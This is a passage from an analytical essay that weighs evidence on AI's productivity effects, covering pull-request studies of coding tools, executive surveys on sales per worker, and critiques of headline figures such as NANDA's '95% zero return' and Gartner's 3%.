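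The study also found that engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft owns the maker of Copilot CLI, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. The difference may also reflect the rollout, because Claude Code went first to particular divisions, whose work and previous habits may have differed. These results are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between the two products.

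### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of work records. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. It provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

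The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change at the same time. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, her output would have risen by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2. The gain linked to her adoption would be 1.5 divided by 1.2, or a factor of 1.25.

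By this method, the gain linked to each developer's use of AI was about 1.46 by April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the rest came with accumulated use. The remaining increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Some of it may also have come from AI, such as automated code review that helped users and non-users alike, so the true effect could be between roughly 1.5 and 2.09.

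The gain could also be lower. Other methods for the same kind of comparison put the average gain after adoption at 14% to 18%, which is not clearly different from zero, although they probably count some of AI's growing effect as a general change over time. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but some of that difference may arise because developers who already have a lot of code to write use AI more. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

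A public target tempts people to produce more pull requests without doing more work. When He and colleagues looked for signs of this, they found few. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting the same work into more pull requests would have made them smaller. The additional pull requests included many new features and bug fixes, not just routine maintenance. Developers were active about one more day a month, but that explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers inflated their counts, but they do not show whether customers wanted the extra features.

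Reviewing became the bottleneck, as in the queue described earlier. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

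The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because neither measure captures service failures or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised the number of pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.46, it added about 14 per developer in April, at roughly $61 each before the cost of reviewing them. That is cheap compared with a programmer's time, if the extra pull requests are worth having. But a return-on-investment model that assumes a fixed licence price of $30 a month would leave out most of this cost.

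The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study. If that had freed 90% of the developers' time for more of the same work, they would have produced ten times as much. They produced at most twice as much, because writing code was only part of their job.

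### Records from many companies

One company's records can't show what is typical. The widest data come from firms that sell software for tracking engineering teams, such as Faros AI and DX, whose figure of 7.76% more pull requests at the median company appeared earlier. *Vibe Coding* reports that Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, published in May 2026, show that individual developers' gains persisted. But review time, bugs per developer and service incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

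Earlier records from more than 10,000 developers led to a similar conclusion. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while measures of how quickly and reliably whole organisations delivered software stayed flat.

Results depend heavily on whom a firm counts, which could help explain the gap between 98% and DX's 7.76%. At the company with the doubling target, heavy users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, so comparing teams that use AI a lot with teams that barely use it could easily give a figure near 98%. A median across companies, many of which may have few heavy users, would be much lower.

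Unlike companies that sell AI, DX and Faros benefit from mixed or worrying results, because they profit when managers believe they need better data to tell whether AI is working. This does not make their records wrong, and software logs are harder to embellish than survey answers. But neither firm assigned AI at random, and teams that adopted it early may have been growing or working on newer code for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in incidents per pull request is a warning, though larger pull requests would also cause more incidents each.

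### The age of the evidence

The studies with the best designs tend to cover the oldest tools.

| Study | Tools | Data from the period | Published | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | 2022 to 2023 | 2025 | Yes |
| Dillon and colleagues | Copilot in office programs | 2023 to 2024 | 2025 | Yes |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in code editors | 2025 | 2026 | No |
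| *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* | Coding agents | January to April 2026 | 2026 | No |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code | To April 2026 | 2026 | No |

The meta-analysis has the same problem. Half of its 16 effect sizes, including the one from the 2023 GitHub Copilot trial, come from tools built on GPT-3 or closely related models that predate ChatGPT. Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average effect stayed at about 0.33, which they interpret as a sign that better models may not be the main source of gains. This is weak evidence, because a study published in 2025 may describe a tool from 2022, and each new study moves a running average only a little.

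The data from He and colleagues were better suited to testing whether better models help. They spanned three releases of Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many programmers considered large advances. AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after Opus 4.5, but developers who used AI did not gain more than non-users after any of the releases. However, only 36 developers still worked without AI by the last release, too few for a precise comparison, and better models may also have helped non-users through automated reviews.

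Trials also get harder to run as tools get more useful. Microsoft's control group wanted Copilot before the trial had finished, and in METR's late-2025 experiment some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Researchers therefore have less evidence about more useful tools. Figures from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to an agent bought today, so the combined 26% from the three company trials can neither confirm nor refute a vendor's claim for a new agent.

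Companies rarely give a new tool to everyone on the same day, so they can still learn something about its effect by choosing at random who gets it first. The electronics manufacturer drew lots for which teams got Copilot first, which cost it almost nothing and denied nobody the tool for long. But it finished the rollout in six weeks, which was too fast for a precise estimate. Even with 3,054 developers, the effect could have been anything from a 30% loss to a 138% gain. A company that spread the same rollout over six months would have a much better estimate, though it would measure only what the new tool adds to the AI its staff already use.

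## What executives report and what revenue implies

Few companies introduce AI in a way that allows such a comparison, so most evidence about its effect on whole firms comes from asking executives. They can see sales and headcount figures that most of their staff cannot. But a company's accounts don't show how much of a change in sales came from AI, so executives have to estimate it, just as workers estimate the minutes they save.

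### The four-country survey

The survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect combines four existing panels of firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank run three, and Macquarie University runs the fourth, in Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives. The American and British panels recruit their members by telephone, confirm their positions and pay them nothing. This is an advantage because people posing as executives can make up a large share of respondents in paid online surveys.

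The researchers defined productivity as "the volume of sales per employee" and asked executives how adopting AI had changed it at their firms over three years. "Volume" should exclude price rises, but some executives probably thought of revenue anyway.

The survey also defined AI broadly, to include robots, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used at least one kind of AI, but only 41% used language models to generate text.

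Executives chose from five answers. The researchers counted a gain or loss of more than 5% as 7.5%, a smaller one as 2.5%, and "no impact" as zero.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average gain, past three years | 0.24% | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.49% | 0.29% |
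| Average gain expected, next three years | 2.25% | 1.86% | 0.87% | 0.92% | 1.44% |

The average gain of 0.29% covers all three years, or about 0.1% a year. It comes almost entirely from the 11% of executives who reported some effect. Dividing 0.29% by 11% gives about 2.6% each, close to the 2.5% that the researchers assigned to any small gain. The average therefore mostly reflects how many executives reported a gain rather than how large those gains were.

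The same calculation gives the expected gain. A quarter of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one, which gives 0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5%, or 1.5%. Including the few who expected a loss lowers this to 1.4%. The other 60% expected no effect over the next three years either.

The "nine in ten" figure combines the more than 90% of executives who reported no effect on employment with the 89% who reported none on productivity. Some may have reported only one effect, so the share reporting neither could be as low as about 79%. It is safer to quote the abstract on the Atlanta Fed's website, where Yotzov and colleagues write that more than 80% reported no impact on either.

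The average for all firms weights each country by its number of responses. Germany supplied about 2,500 of the nearly 6,000 responses, far more than the United States. Weighting by the size of the four economies instead would move the expected gain closer to the American 2.25% but would hardly change the gain so far, which was about the same in the three larger countries.

American firms were the most likely to use AI, yet they reported one of the smallest gains. Australian firms were the least likely to use it and reported the largest. This may mean little, because the comparison covers only four countries and small firms count as much as large ones in the Australian figures. But it shows that the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to how much they gain from it.

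Yotzov and colleagues offer two reasons to trust the answers. The panels' reports of sales and employment have tracked national statistics for years, and firms that forecast faster growth usually do grow faster. But a firm that expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's typically grew only about five points faster. More importantly, both checks concern total sales, which executives can look up, so they don't show whether executives can tell how much of their sales came from AI.

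The American employees whose forecasts are discussed above also reported an average gain of 0.49% in their employers' sales per worker over the past three years. American executives reported about half that, 0.24%, but expected more than the employees did from the next three years. General enthusiasm for AI, or a lack of it, therefore can't explain the executives' answers.

### The survey of finance executives

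A second survey, mostly of chief financial officers, allows a more direct test because its questions covered productivity in two ways. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, analysed answers from 734 executives in the United States. Most belong to the panel mentioned earlier, which had a response rate of 24%. The rate was 45% among panel members who had answered at least one of its surveys in 2024 or 2025. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million.

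Executives stated how their firm's use of AI had changed a list of outcomes over the past 12 months, and how they expected it to change them over the next 12. One outcome was labour productivity, described as output per worker. The answer is the *reported* gain. Revenue and total employment were also on the list, and from those answers the researchers calculated an *implied* gain:

implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

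Productivity here is revenue divided by the number of employees, and the growth of a ratio is roughly the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and cut its staff by 3%, the implied gain is 6%. (The exact figure is 1.03 ÷ 0.97, or 6.2%.)

The executives did not give exact percentages. They chose from seven bands, and the researchers turned each band into a number.

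| Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Increased by more than 10% | +15% |
| Increased by 5.1% to 10% | +7.5% |
| Increased by 1% to 5% | +3% |
| Little to no change | 0 |
| Decreased, in the same three bands | −3%, −7.5%, −15% |
| Unsure or not applicable | Left out |

This makes the figures for single firms very rough. A firm where AI added 1% to revenue and removed 1% of jobs has a true gain of about 2%, but the method counts it as 6%. Averages over hundreds of firms are more reliable. When Baslandze and colleagues used the bottom or the top of each band instead of the middle, the reported gain was still larger than the implied one.

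Leaving out the unsure executives could inflate the averages if AI has had no effect at most of their firms. In the March version of the paper, 699 of nearly 750 executives gave a figure for their 2025 gain, averaging 1.8%. If the rest had gained nothing, the average would fall only to about 1.7%.

The survey also counts a blank answer as zero if the firm reported no investment in AI, according to *Codebook*, a guide to the survey's data by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues. About four in ten firms had made no such investment in 2025, so the averages describe American firms in general and not just AI's customers.

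| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain, average | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain, average | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Reported gain, median executive | 0 | 3% |
| Implied gain, median executive | 0 | 0 |

The implied averages are the same in the March and May versions. The May version also gives "median" implied gains for 2026 of 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones (at least 500 employees). These must be averages, because no combination of the numbers in the bands produces a median like 1.62%.

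The median finance executive reported no gain for 2025, which brings this survey closer to the four-country one. The results are closer still for questions about sales. Between a tenth and a quarter of the finance executives gave answers that imply a gain, and 11% of the executives in the four-country survey reported some effect. When asked about output per worker, between a quarter and a half of the finance executives reported a gain. The share of firms found to have gained from AI can therefore depend on whether a survey asks about sales or output.

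The two surveys still disagree on the average. An implied gain of 0.6% in one year is more than twice the 0.24% that American executives reported over three years. Part of the difference arises because the finance survey counts gains in its top band as 15%, while the four-country survey counts them as 7.5%. Executives who completed a long questionnaire about AI may also have been more interested in it than those who answered a few extra questions in a regular monthly survey. But both averages, and even the reported 1.8%, are far below the 8% or more of the working day that OpenAI's customers said they saved.

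### Delayed revenue or overestimated productivity

In the abstract of the March version, Baslandze and colleagues describe the gap as one between "perceived" and "measured" gains, but both figures come from the same executives' opinions rather than measurements. The implied gain is based on their opinions about how AI affected revenue and staff numbers, and it could be the less accurate of the two.

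The results by size of firm show where the reported gains failed to appear.

| Average change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +1.67% | +2.97% | +2.10% | +3.06% |
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.82% | +1.04% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.01% | −0.70% |
| Operating costs other than labour | +0.16% | +0.09% | +0.03% | −0.32% |

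A firm whose workers produce 2% more must sell more, employ fewer people, cut its prices, build up stock, or use the extra output internally. In 2025, revenue accounted for about a third of the reported gain at small firms and half at large ones. Employment and other costs hardly changed.

Baslandze and colleagues think the rest will probably appear later, because firms are still experimenting and learning, and some improvements in quality have not yet reached revenue. They compare this to the "productivity J-curve", which the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed from earlier technologies. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to spend working hours training people and redesigning its work. Those hours produce nothing the firm can sell yet, so measured productivity at first falls or grows slowly. Later the firm benefits from the new methods, and measured productivity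 rises faster than the technology alone would explain, which gives the curve its J shape.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and AI makes each of them 2% more productive. In the first year, three of them spend all their time setting up the new system. The other 97 produce as much as 98.9 workers did before, so measured productivity falls by 1.1%. In the second year, the three return to their usual work, and all 100 produce as much as 102 did before. Measured productivity then grows by 3.1%, although the true gain is still 2%. An executive who reported a 2% gain in the first year would have been right, even though revenue had fallen.

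The rival explanation is that executives overestimate the gain. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and an executive who relies on her staff's impressions will repeat their mistakes. If she approved the purchase, she may also be inclined to see a gain. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that optimism can influence survey answers.

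The reported gain for 2025 and the implied gain expected for 2026 are both 1.8%, and the two roughly match in each of the four sectors the researchers compared. This is the most striking evidence for a delay, because it is the expected result if revenue takes a year to catch up with productivity.

But the 2026 figure is a forecast, which the same executives made on the same day, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up. Executives who overestimated their firms' productivity in 2025 would naturally expect more sales in 2026, and the two averages could then match anyway. The averages could also match if the firms that reported large gains weren't the ones that expected higher revenue. If the delay is real, the firms that reported large gains for 2025 should be the ones that expect their revenue per worker to rise in 2026. The researchers have published the answers of about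 600 executives, so others can check this.

Asking the executives again at the end of 2026 would be a better test. If the revenue was just delayed, their answers about 2026 should imply a gain of about 1.8%. If they had overestimated, the implied gain should stay nearer 0.6%, perhaps with another optimistic forecast for 2027. Even a rise to 1.8% would be ambiguous, because AI tools improved greatly during 2026 and could have raised revenue without any delayed benefit from 2025.

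The effort the J-curve requires is a reason to doubt that it explains the whole gap. To account for the 1.2-percentage-point difference between reported and implied gains for 2025, firms would have had to devote about 1.2% of their staff's time to preparing for AI. At a firm with 118 employees, that is 1.4 people working full time for a year. The median firm spent no more than $5,000 on AI in 2025, and firms spend most of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training. Those budgets exclude staff time, so a large hidden effort is possible. But the gap comes mostly from the minority of firms that reported gains, and those firms would have had to divert an even larger share of their staff's time.

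The quality explanation has hardly any data behind it. The researchers asked about the quality of products and services only in a late wave of the survey and received 42 answers. Better quality could well matter, especially for firms that can't raise prices mid-contract, but this survey can't establish how much.

In a sample weighted to resemble American firms, those that had invested in AI in 2025 reported productivity gains 3.5 points larger than those that had not, but the gains implied by their revenue were only 0.8 points larger. Among the firms that had invested, those that spent more did not report clearly larger gains.

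Reported and implied gains also varied with firms' reasons for investing. In the same weighted analysis, executives who had invested mainly to improve decisions and management reported gains 2.7 points larger than other investors, but their implied gains were no larger. Those who had invested to reach or serve customers better had implied gains 1.8 points larger. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that better management takes longer to affect revenue. It is also easy to believe that decisions have improved and hard to check, whereas a firm soon notices whether it has more customers.

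Both explanations can be true. Some revenue probably arrives late, particularly at firms that are rebuilding their products around AI. At a typical firm that has bought a few subscriptions, most of the gap seems more likely to come from overestimation and from saved time that staff don't turn into anything the firm sells.

### Why executives may understate the gains

Executives can also miss real gains. The first reason is that when a survey offers answers in bands, a small gain may be reported as no gain. In the four-country survey, an executive whose firm had gained 0.5% from AI over three years could have chosen "no impact" or a gain of less than 5%. Many would have chosen "no impact", since a firm's sales per employee can easily change by several per cent for other reasons.

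This could change the average a lot, because 89% of executives gave that answer. The table shows what the average would be if their firms had actually gained a little.

| True average gain at firms that answered "no impact" | Average gain for all firms over three years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29% |
| 0.25% | 0.51% |
| 0.5% | 0.74% |
| 1% | 1.18% |

If rounding hid a gain of 1%, the true average would be four times the published one but still only about 0.4% a year, so rounding can't explain the gap between executives' answers and vendors' figures. Rounding can also raise the average, because the researchers counted a 1% gain as 2.5% when an executive reported it as small.

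The finance survey has a similar problem, since it offered no answer between "little to no change" and a rise of at least 1%. Suppose AI raised a firm's output per worker by 1.2% and its revenue by 0.8%. The reported gain would count as 3% and the implied gain as zero, making a 0.4-point difference look like three points. Part of the gap between reported and implied gains may come from this threshold. Using the top or bottom of each band would not remove the effect if "little to no change" still counted as zero.

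Executives may also not know about some of the AI their staff use, such as free chatbots or AI features in software the firm already had. If these raise sales, executives see the increase but credit it to something else, such as a good sales team. The finance survey could miss such gains entirely, because it recorded a blank answer as zero if the firm had not invested in AI. American employees reported twice the past gain that executives did, which fits this explanation, though employees may have been thinking of their own work.

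*Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) describes a survey of 123 senior managers and executives, roughly 70% of whom did not measure AI's effect. A common answer was "We estimate 10% productivity improvement, but it's difficult to measure". Yen invests in companies that sell AI to businesses, and the sample is small, but the result fits the Genpact survey, in which few firms could link their AI spending to profit and loss.

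Executives who haven't measured the gain don't necessarily understate it. One may choose "no impact" because she has no evidence of any, or she may guess 10%. Her choice probably depends partly on how the question is worded. She thinks of a number she knows, which has not obviously changed, when asked about sales per employee, but she may think of how quickly her staff now write reports when asked about output per worker.

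Many of the executives who reported no effect were probably right, though. A firm with revenue of $46 million that spends less than $5,000 a year on AI would need an extraordinary return to notice any effect on sales. Even the $35,000 that the median firm planned to spend in 2026 is less than 0.1% of that revenue. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025, so many firms in the four-country survey had used it for only a small part of the three years they were asked about. The executives' answers are good evidence that AI had not changed most businesses by the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence about what a firm gains once it uses AI heavily.

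### Checks against company accounts

Researchers can avoid relying on executives' estimates by comparing firms' use of AI, or their attitudes to it, with their published results. The simplest comparison looks at large companies as a group. Peck reports data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, outside the seven biggest technology companies. Slok concludes that AI has produced no financial payoff there.

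The conclusion is too strong. Many other things affect revenue per worker, so a gain of 0.6% a year from AI would be too small to detect. But flat revenue does make very large gains unlikely. If most employees at these companies saved 40 minutes a day and turned all of that time into extra sales, revenue per worker would have risen by about 9% unless something else had cancelled out the whole increase.

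In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, says he and his colleagues compared listed American companies and found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their firms' productivity. They also analysed comments about AI in millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. But firms whose employees wrote more favourably about AI tended to be more productive, judging by their financial reports.

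Managers of listed companies have a reason to sound enthusiastic about AI to investors, whatever the results. If nearly all of them do, readers can't tell from their optimism which firms gain from AI. The finding is a good reason to ignore what a company tells investors about its AI productivity. It is a weaker reason to doubt answers to a central bank's survey, where executives have much less to gain from exaggerating.

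Ma interprets the result for employees as evidence that fear of losing their jobs makes people use AI less well, which lowers productivity. The cause could also run the other way, since a company in trouble is more likely to cut jobs and blame AI, and its employees are then more likely to complain about AI in their reviews. People with a grievance may also be more likely to write Glassdoor reviews. But employees may simply know more than their managers about whether the tools work, in which case a buyer would learn more from a few conversations with staff who use the product than from a chief executive whom the vendor offers as a reference.

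## Surveys that find little or no return

Surveys that find little or no return from AI need the same scrutiny as vendors' claims. A reader should ask who answered, what they were asked, what counted as success, how long buyers had to achieve it, and who benefits from the result. Several of the best-known sceptical figures of 2025 and 2026 are weak on these points, and journalists often changed their meaning when reporting them.

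### "Zero return" at 95% of organisations

The most famous figure comes from Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on the $30 billion to $40 billion that companies had invested in generative AI. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They called their findings preliminary.

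The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Stage reached | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Only the 5% in the last column counts as success. The other 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never piloted a task-specific tool and so can't have failed with one. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded.

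The 95% also includes companies that had successfully introduced a general chatbot. Challapally and colleagues didn't count these as successes because chatbots mainly help individuals work faster and do little for profit. But for task-specific tools, they counted a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity as a success even if profit didn't change. The same productivity gain could therefore count as a success with a task-specific tool and as no return with a chatbot.

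Their definition of success also changes within the report. In a note to the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had a marked effect. The executive summary describes the 5% once as tools that reached production and once as pilots "extracting millions in value". The appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and a return measured six months after the pilot. Six months is short, since large companies took nine months or more to get from pilot to full implementation, according to the report. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that this window may understate success.

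If the 5% comes from the interviews, it represents two or three organisations. Three successes out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%, which doesn't account for any bias in which organisations agreed to talk.

The interview questions in the appendix include "Have you observed measurable ROI from any GenAI deployment?" The answers could have settled the matter, but the report doesn't give the number of executives who said yes. According to the report, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. Any mix of those rates would mean that roughly a third or more of projects were deployed. The researchers warn that organisations defined success differently, which may explain some of the conflict with the headline figure of 95% failure, but that figure needs firmer evidence.

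The interviews are more useful than the headline result. Many people who used ChatGPT every day found their company's specialised tools rigid. Staff at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, but only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Some organisations saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts. Bordoloi (2025) complained in *95% Companies Failing with AI?* that the researchers had led with their most sensational result and that readers had missed the employees' own use of AI.

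### How the 95% changed in the retelling

Fortune (2025) spread the figure in August, when it reported that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". The study did not test for this. The article also described the evidence as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, which would make the study look much larger than it was. A day later, a second Fortune article (2025) gave the correct sample and described employees' personal use of AI.

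The figure was still circulating in October 2026, when TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) described it as showing that 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits. Retellings had changed "organisations" to "pilots" and then "implementations", and had turned a claim about "zero return" into one about revenue and then one about profit. A failure rate of three quarters among organisations that ran a pilot would be a poor result, but it is a different claim from any of these.

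The advisory firm ISG objected to using profit as the test. According to ISG's *Everyone Has a Pilot and a Copilot*, the average large company in its study had between 1,500 and 2,000 software applications, which makes a change in profit hard to trace to any one of them. ISG asked 400 large companies about their three best-funded AI pilots and found that about a third of the AI uses in production were exceeding their own measures of success. That result probably overstates AI's success, because it leaves out projects that never reached production and smaller ones with little funding.

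### Below target

Gartner's figure from October 2026 measures savings against each organisation's own target. Gibson (2026) reported in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* that 97% of organisations are "unable to achieve desired cost savings through productivity alone". The 97% includes a company that wanted to save 10% and saved 8%, as well as one that reached its 10% partly by cancelling an outside contract.

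News reports describe the remaining 3% differently. The headline of *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (Kelly, 2026) presents them as the companies that have recorded any cost savings, although the article's summary includes the word "desired". TechSpot describes them as exceeding their targets. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) describes them as having met goals for both productivity and savings.

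Neither Gibson nor TechSpot gives the question behind the 3% or the number of organisations that answered it, so readers cannot judge whether the figure is accurate. Gibson's article gives sample sizes only for two other findings. In a survey of 297 heads of human resources, 78% said their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value, and in a survey of 1,865 employees, respondents spent 21% of the time AI saved them on more innovative work.

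CV Viverito, the Gartner analyst who presented the research, concluded that organisations "will not generate cost savings from AI at this point". The figure doesn't show this, because many companies could have saved money but less than they wanted. Viverito also said that companies could free up staff time but struggled to use it well. In Gartner's early 2026 survey of employees, only 19% reported no time savings, which fits that view, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned*.

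The failure rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers define success. Gartner (2025) told a conference that one AI initiative in three improves productivity, one in five delivers a measurable return and one in 50 delivers "disruptive value". The same data could therefore support a headline that 67%, 80% or 98% of initiatives fail.

An earlier Bain survey shows how far apart two true summaries can be. Generative AI met or exceeded expectations in about 80% of cases at the companies that had seriously adopted it, yet only 23% of all respondents said it had brought more revenue or lower costs. The 23% is what remains after four successive conditions:

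0.59 (adopted) × 0.80 (met expectations) × 0.62 (better results) × 0.78 (measurable in revenue or costs) ≈ 0.23

A vendor could quote the 80% and a sceptic could turn the 23% into a 77% failure rate.

### Savings under 10%, and savings nobody measured

Bain's 2026 survey has a larger and better described sample than NANDA's or the one behind Gartner's 3% figure, but its main figure is also easy to misread. Nearly 40% of the companies that measured their savings fell in the lowest band, which groups a company that saved nothing with one that saved 9%, so the survey doesn't show how many companies gained nothing.

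The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* adds that 43% of companies saved more than 10%, including 14% that saved more than 21%. Slightly more companies were therefore above 10% than below it. That is hard to reconcile with the headline of PitchBook's *40% of executives thought AI could save up to 20%*, which continues "It didn't deliver." Companies did miss their targets, but the typical shortfall was about a fifth, according to the earlier rough calculation from Bain's bands.

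Bain's brief also leaves out how many of the 951 companies measured their savings. If half did, the 40% would be a fifth of the sample. The brief doesn't give the wording of the question either, so executives may have reported savings on the process they automated or on the whole company's costs. Cutting 10% from a process that accounts for 3% of a company's costs saves the company 0.3%.

A company that hasn't measured its return may have gained, lost or broken even. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue and found that about 11% of organisations didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. The companies Gartner calls low performers didn't know the return on 29% of their AI initiatives, while high performers reported positive returns on 81% of theirs.

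Gartner defines high performers as companies that constantly track returns and regularly reallocate or stop projects that do badly. Stopping failing projects raises the success rate of those that remain, even if the company is no better at using AI. The comparison between high performers and other companies is therefore weak evidence that keeping records makes AI profitable, though it is still a good argument for keeping them.

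Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix to true AI*, gave an even lower figure at the end of November 2026. The article reported that only 3% of nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies had a reported financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue. Most of the reported benefits were time savings. The count comes from the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute, whose chief executive, Paul Cheek, is an MIT professor.

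The other 97% includes any project that saved money without anyone publishing the amount. The 3% is also a share of projects, so it is a poor guide to how many companies benefit. The S&P 500 has about 500 companies, so 17,000 projects is about 34 per company, and 3% of those is about one. The successes are surely not spread evenly, but if they were, every company would have one AI project with a financial result, and a survey of companies could report complete success from the same records. Gartner's 3% is unrelated, because it counts organisations.

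Some surveys count abandoned projects instead. S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production had risen from 17% to 42%. But abandoning most initiatives can be sensible. A company that drops nine of ten cheap pilots still makes money if the tenth earns more than all ten cost.

### No change in revenue or costs

PwC's annual survey of chief executives is the only one of these that lets a reader work out how many companies reported no gain. For *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025. It asked separately how AI had affected their company's revenue and its costs over the previous 12 months, and weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy.

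The result that made the news is that 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs. The full set of answers is more informative.

| Effect of AI over 12 months | Share of chief executives |
|---|---|
| Higher revenue and lower costs | 12% |
| Higher revenue, but not lower costs | 18% |
| Lower costs, but not higher revenue | 14% |
| No change in either | 42% |
| Neither benefit, and a worse result on at least one | 14% |

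Of the CEOs surveyed, 44% reported at least one financial benefit from AI, and 14% reported that AI had done harm, nearly always by raising costs without raising revenue. Search Engine Journal's headline *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI* understates the share with no revenue gain. Only 30% reported higher revenue, so the correct figure is 70%.

The answers don't include the size of any change, so a 0.1% rise in revenue because of AI and a 10% rise both count as an increase. The question also leaves out any benefit that did not reach the accounts within a year, such as better work for the same price. Many of the companies had hardly started using AI. Only 22% of the chief executives were using it to a large or very large extent to generate demand, and the share was lower for every other part of the business in the survey. For a company that uses little AI, "no change" is the expected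 answer and doesn't mean that an investment failed.

### What advisers gain from bad news

Vendors have an obvious reason to want the studies they pay for to find a high return. Firms that sell advice on AI gain most when a survey finds that most buyers fail and a few succeed, because that result suggests that AI is worth buying but that most companies need help with it.

The surveys from NANDA, Gartner, Bain and PwC all have this pattern, and in each, the few that succeeded did something close to what the publisher offers. NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) develops infrastructure for AI agents. Challapally and colleagues conclude that companies need tools that remember and learn, name NANDA among the frameworks that will decide which vendors succeed, and warn that time to act is running out. Gartner directs its clients to further research on how high performers differ.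 Bain ends with five recommendations, including redesigning how the whole company operates. PwC advises companies to "build AI foundations" and links to the NANDA report in the same passage.

The website State of AI argues that Bain's least flattering findings are its most credible because Bain has a formal alliance with OpenAI. But a consultancy that sells help with disappointing AI projects also benefits when projects disappoint, so its low figures need checking as much as its high ones.

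None of this makes the counts wrong. PwC published answers that show both the 44% and the 56%, and a firm that invented survey results would risk its reputation. The incentive probably influences the counts less than the headline and the explanation of why some companies succeed.
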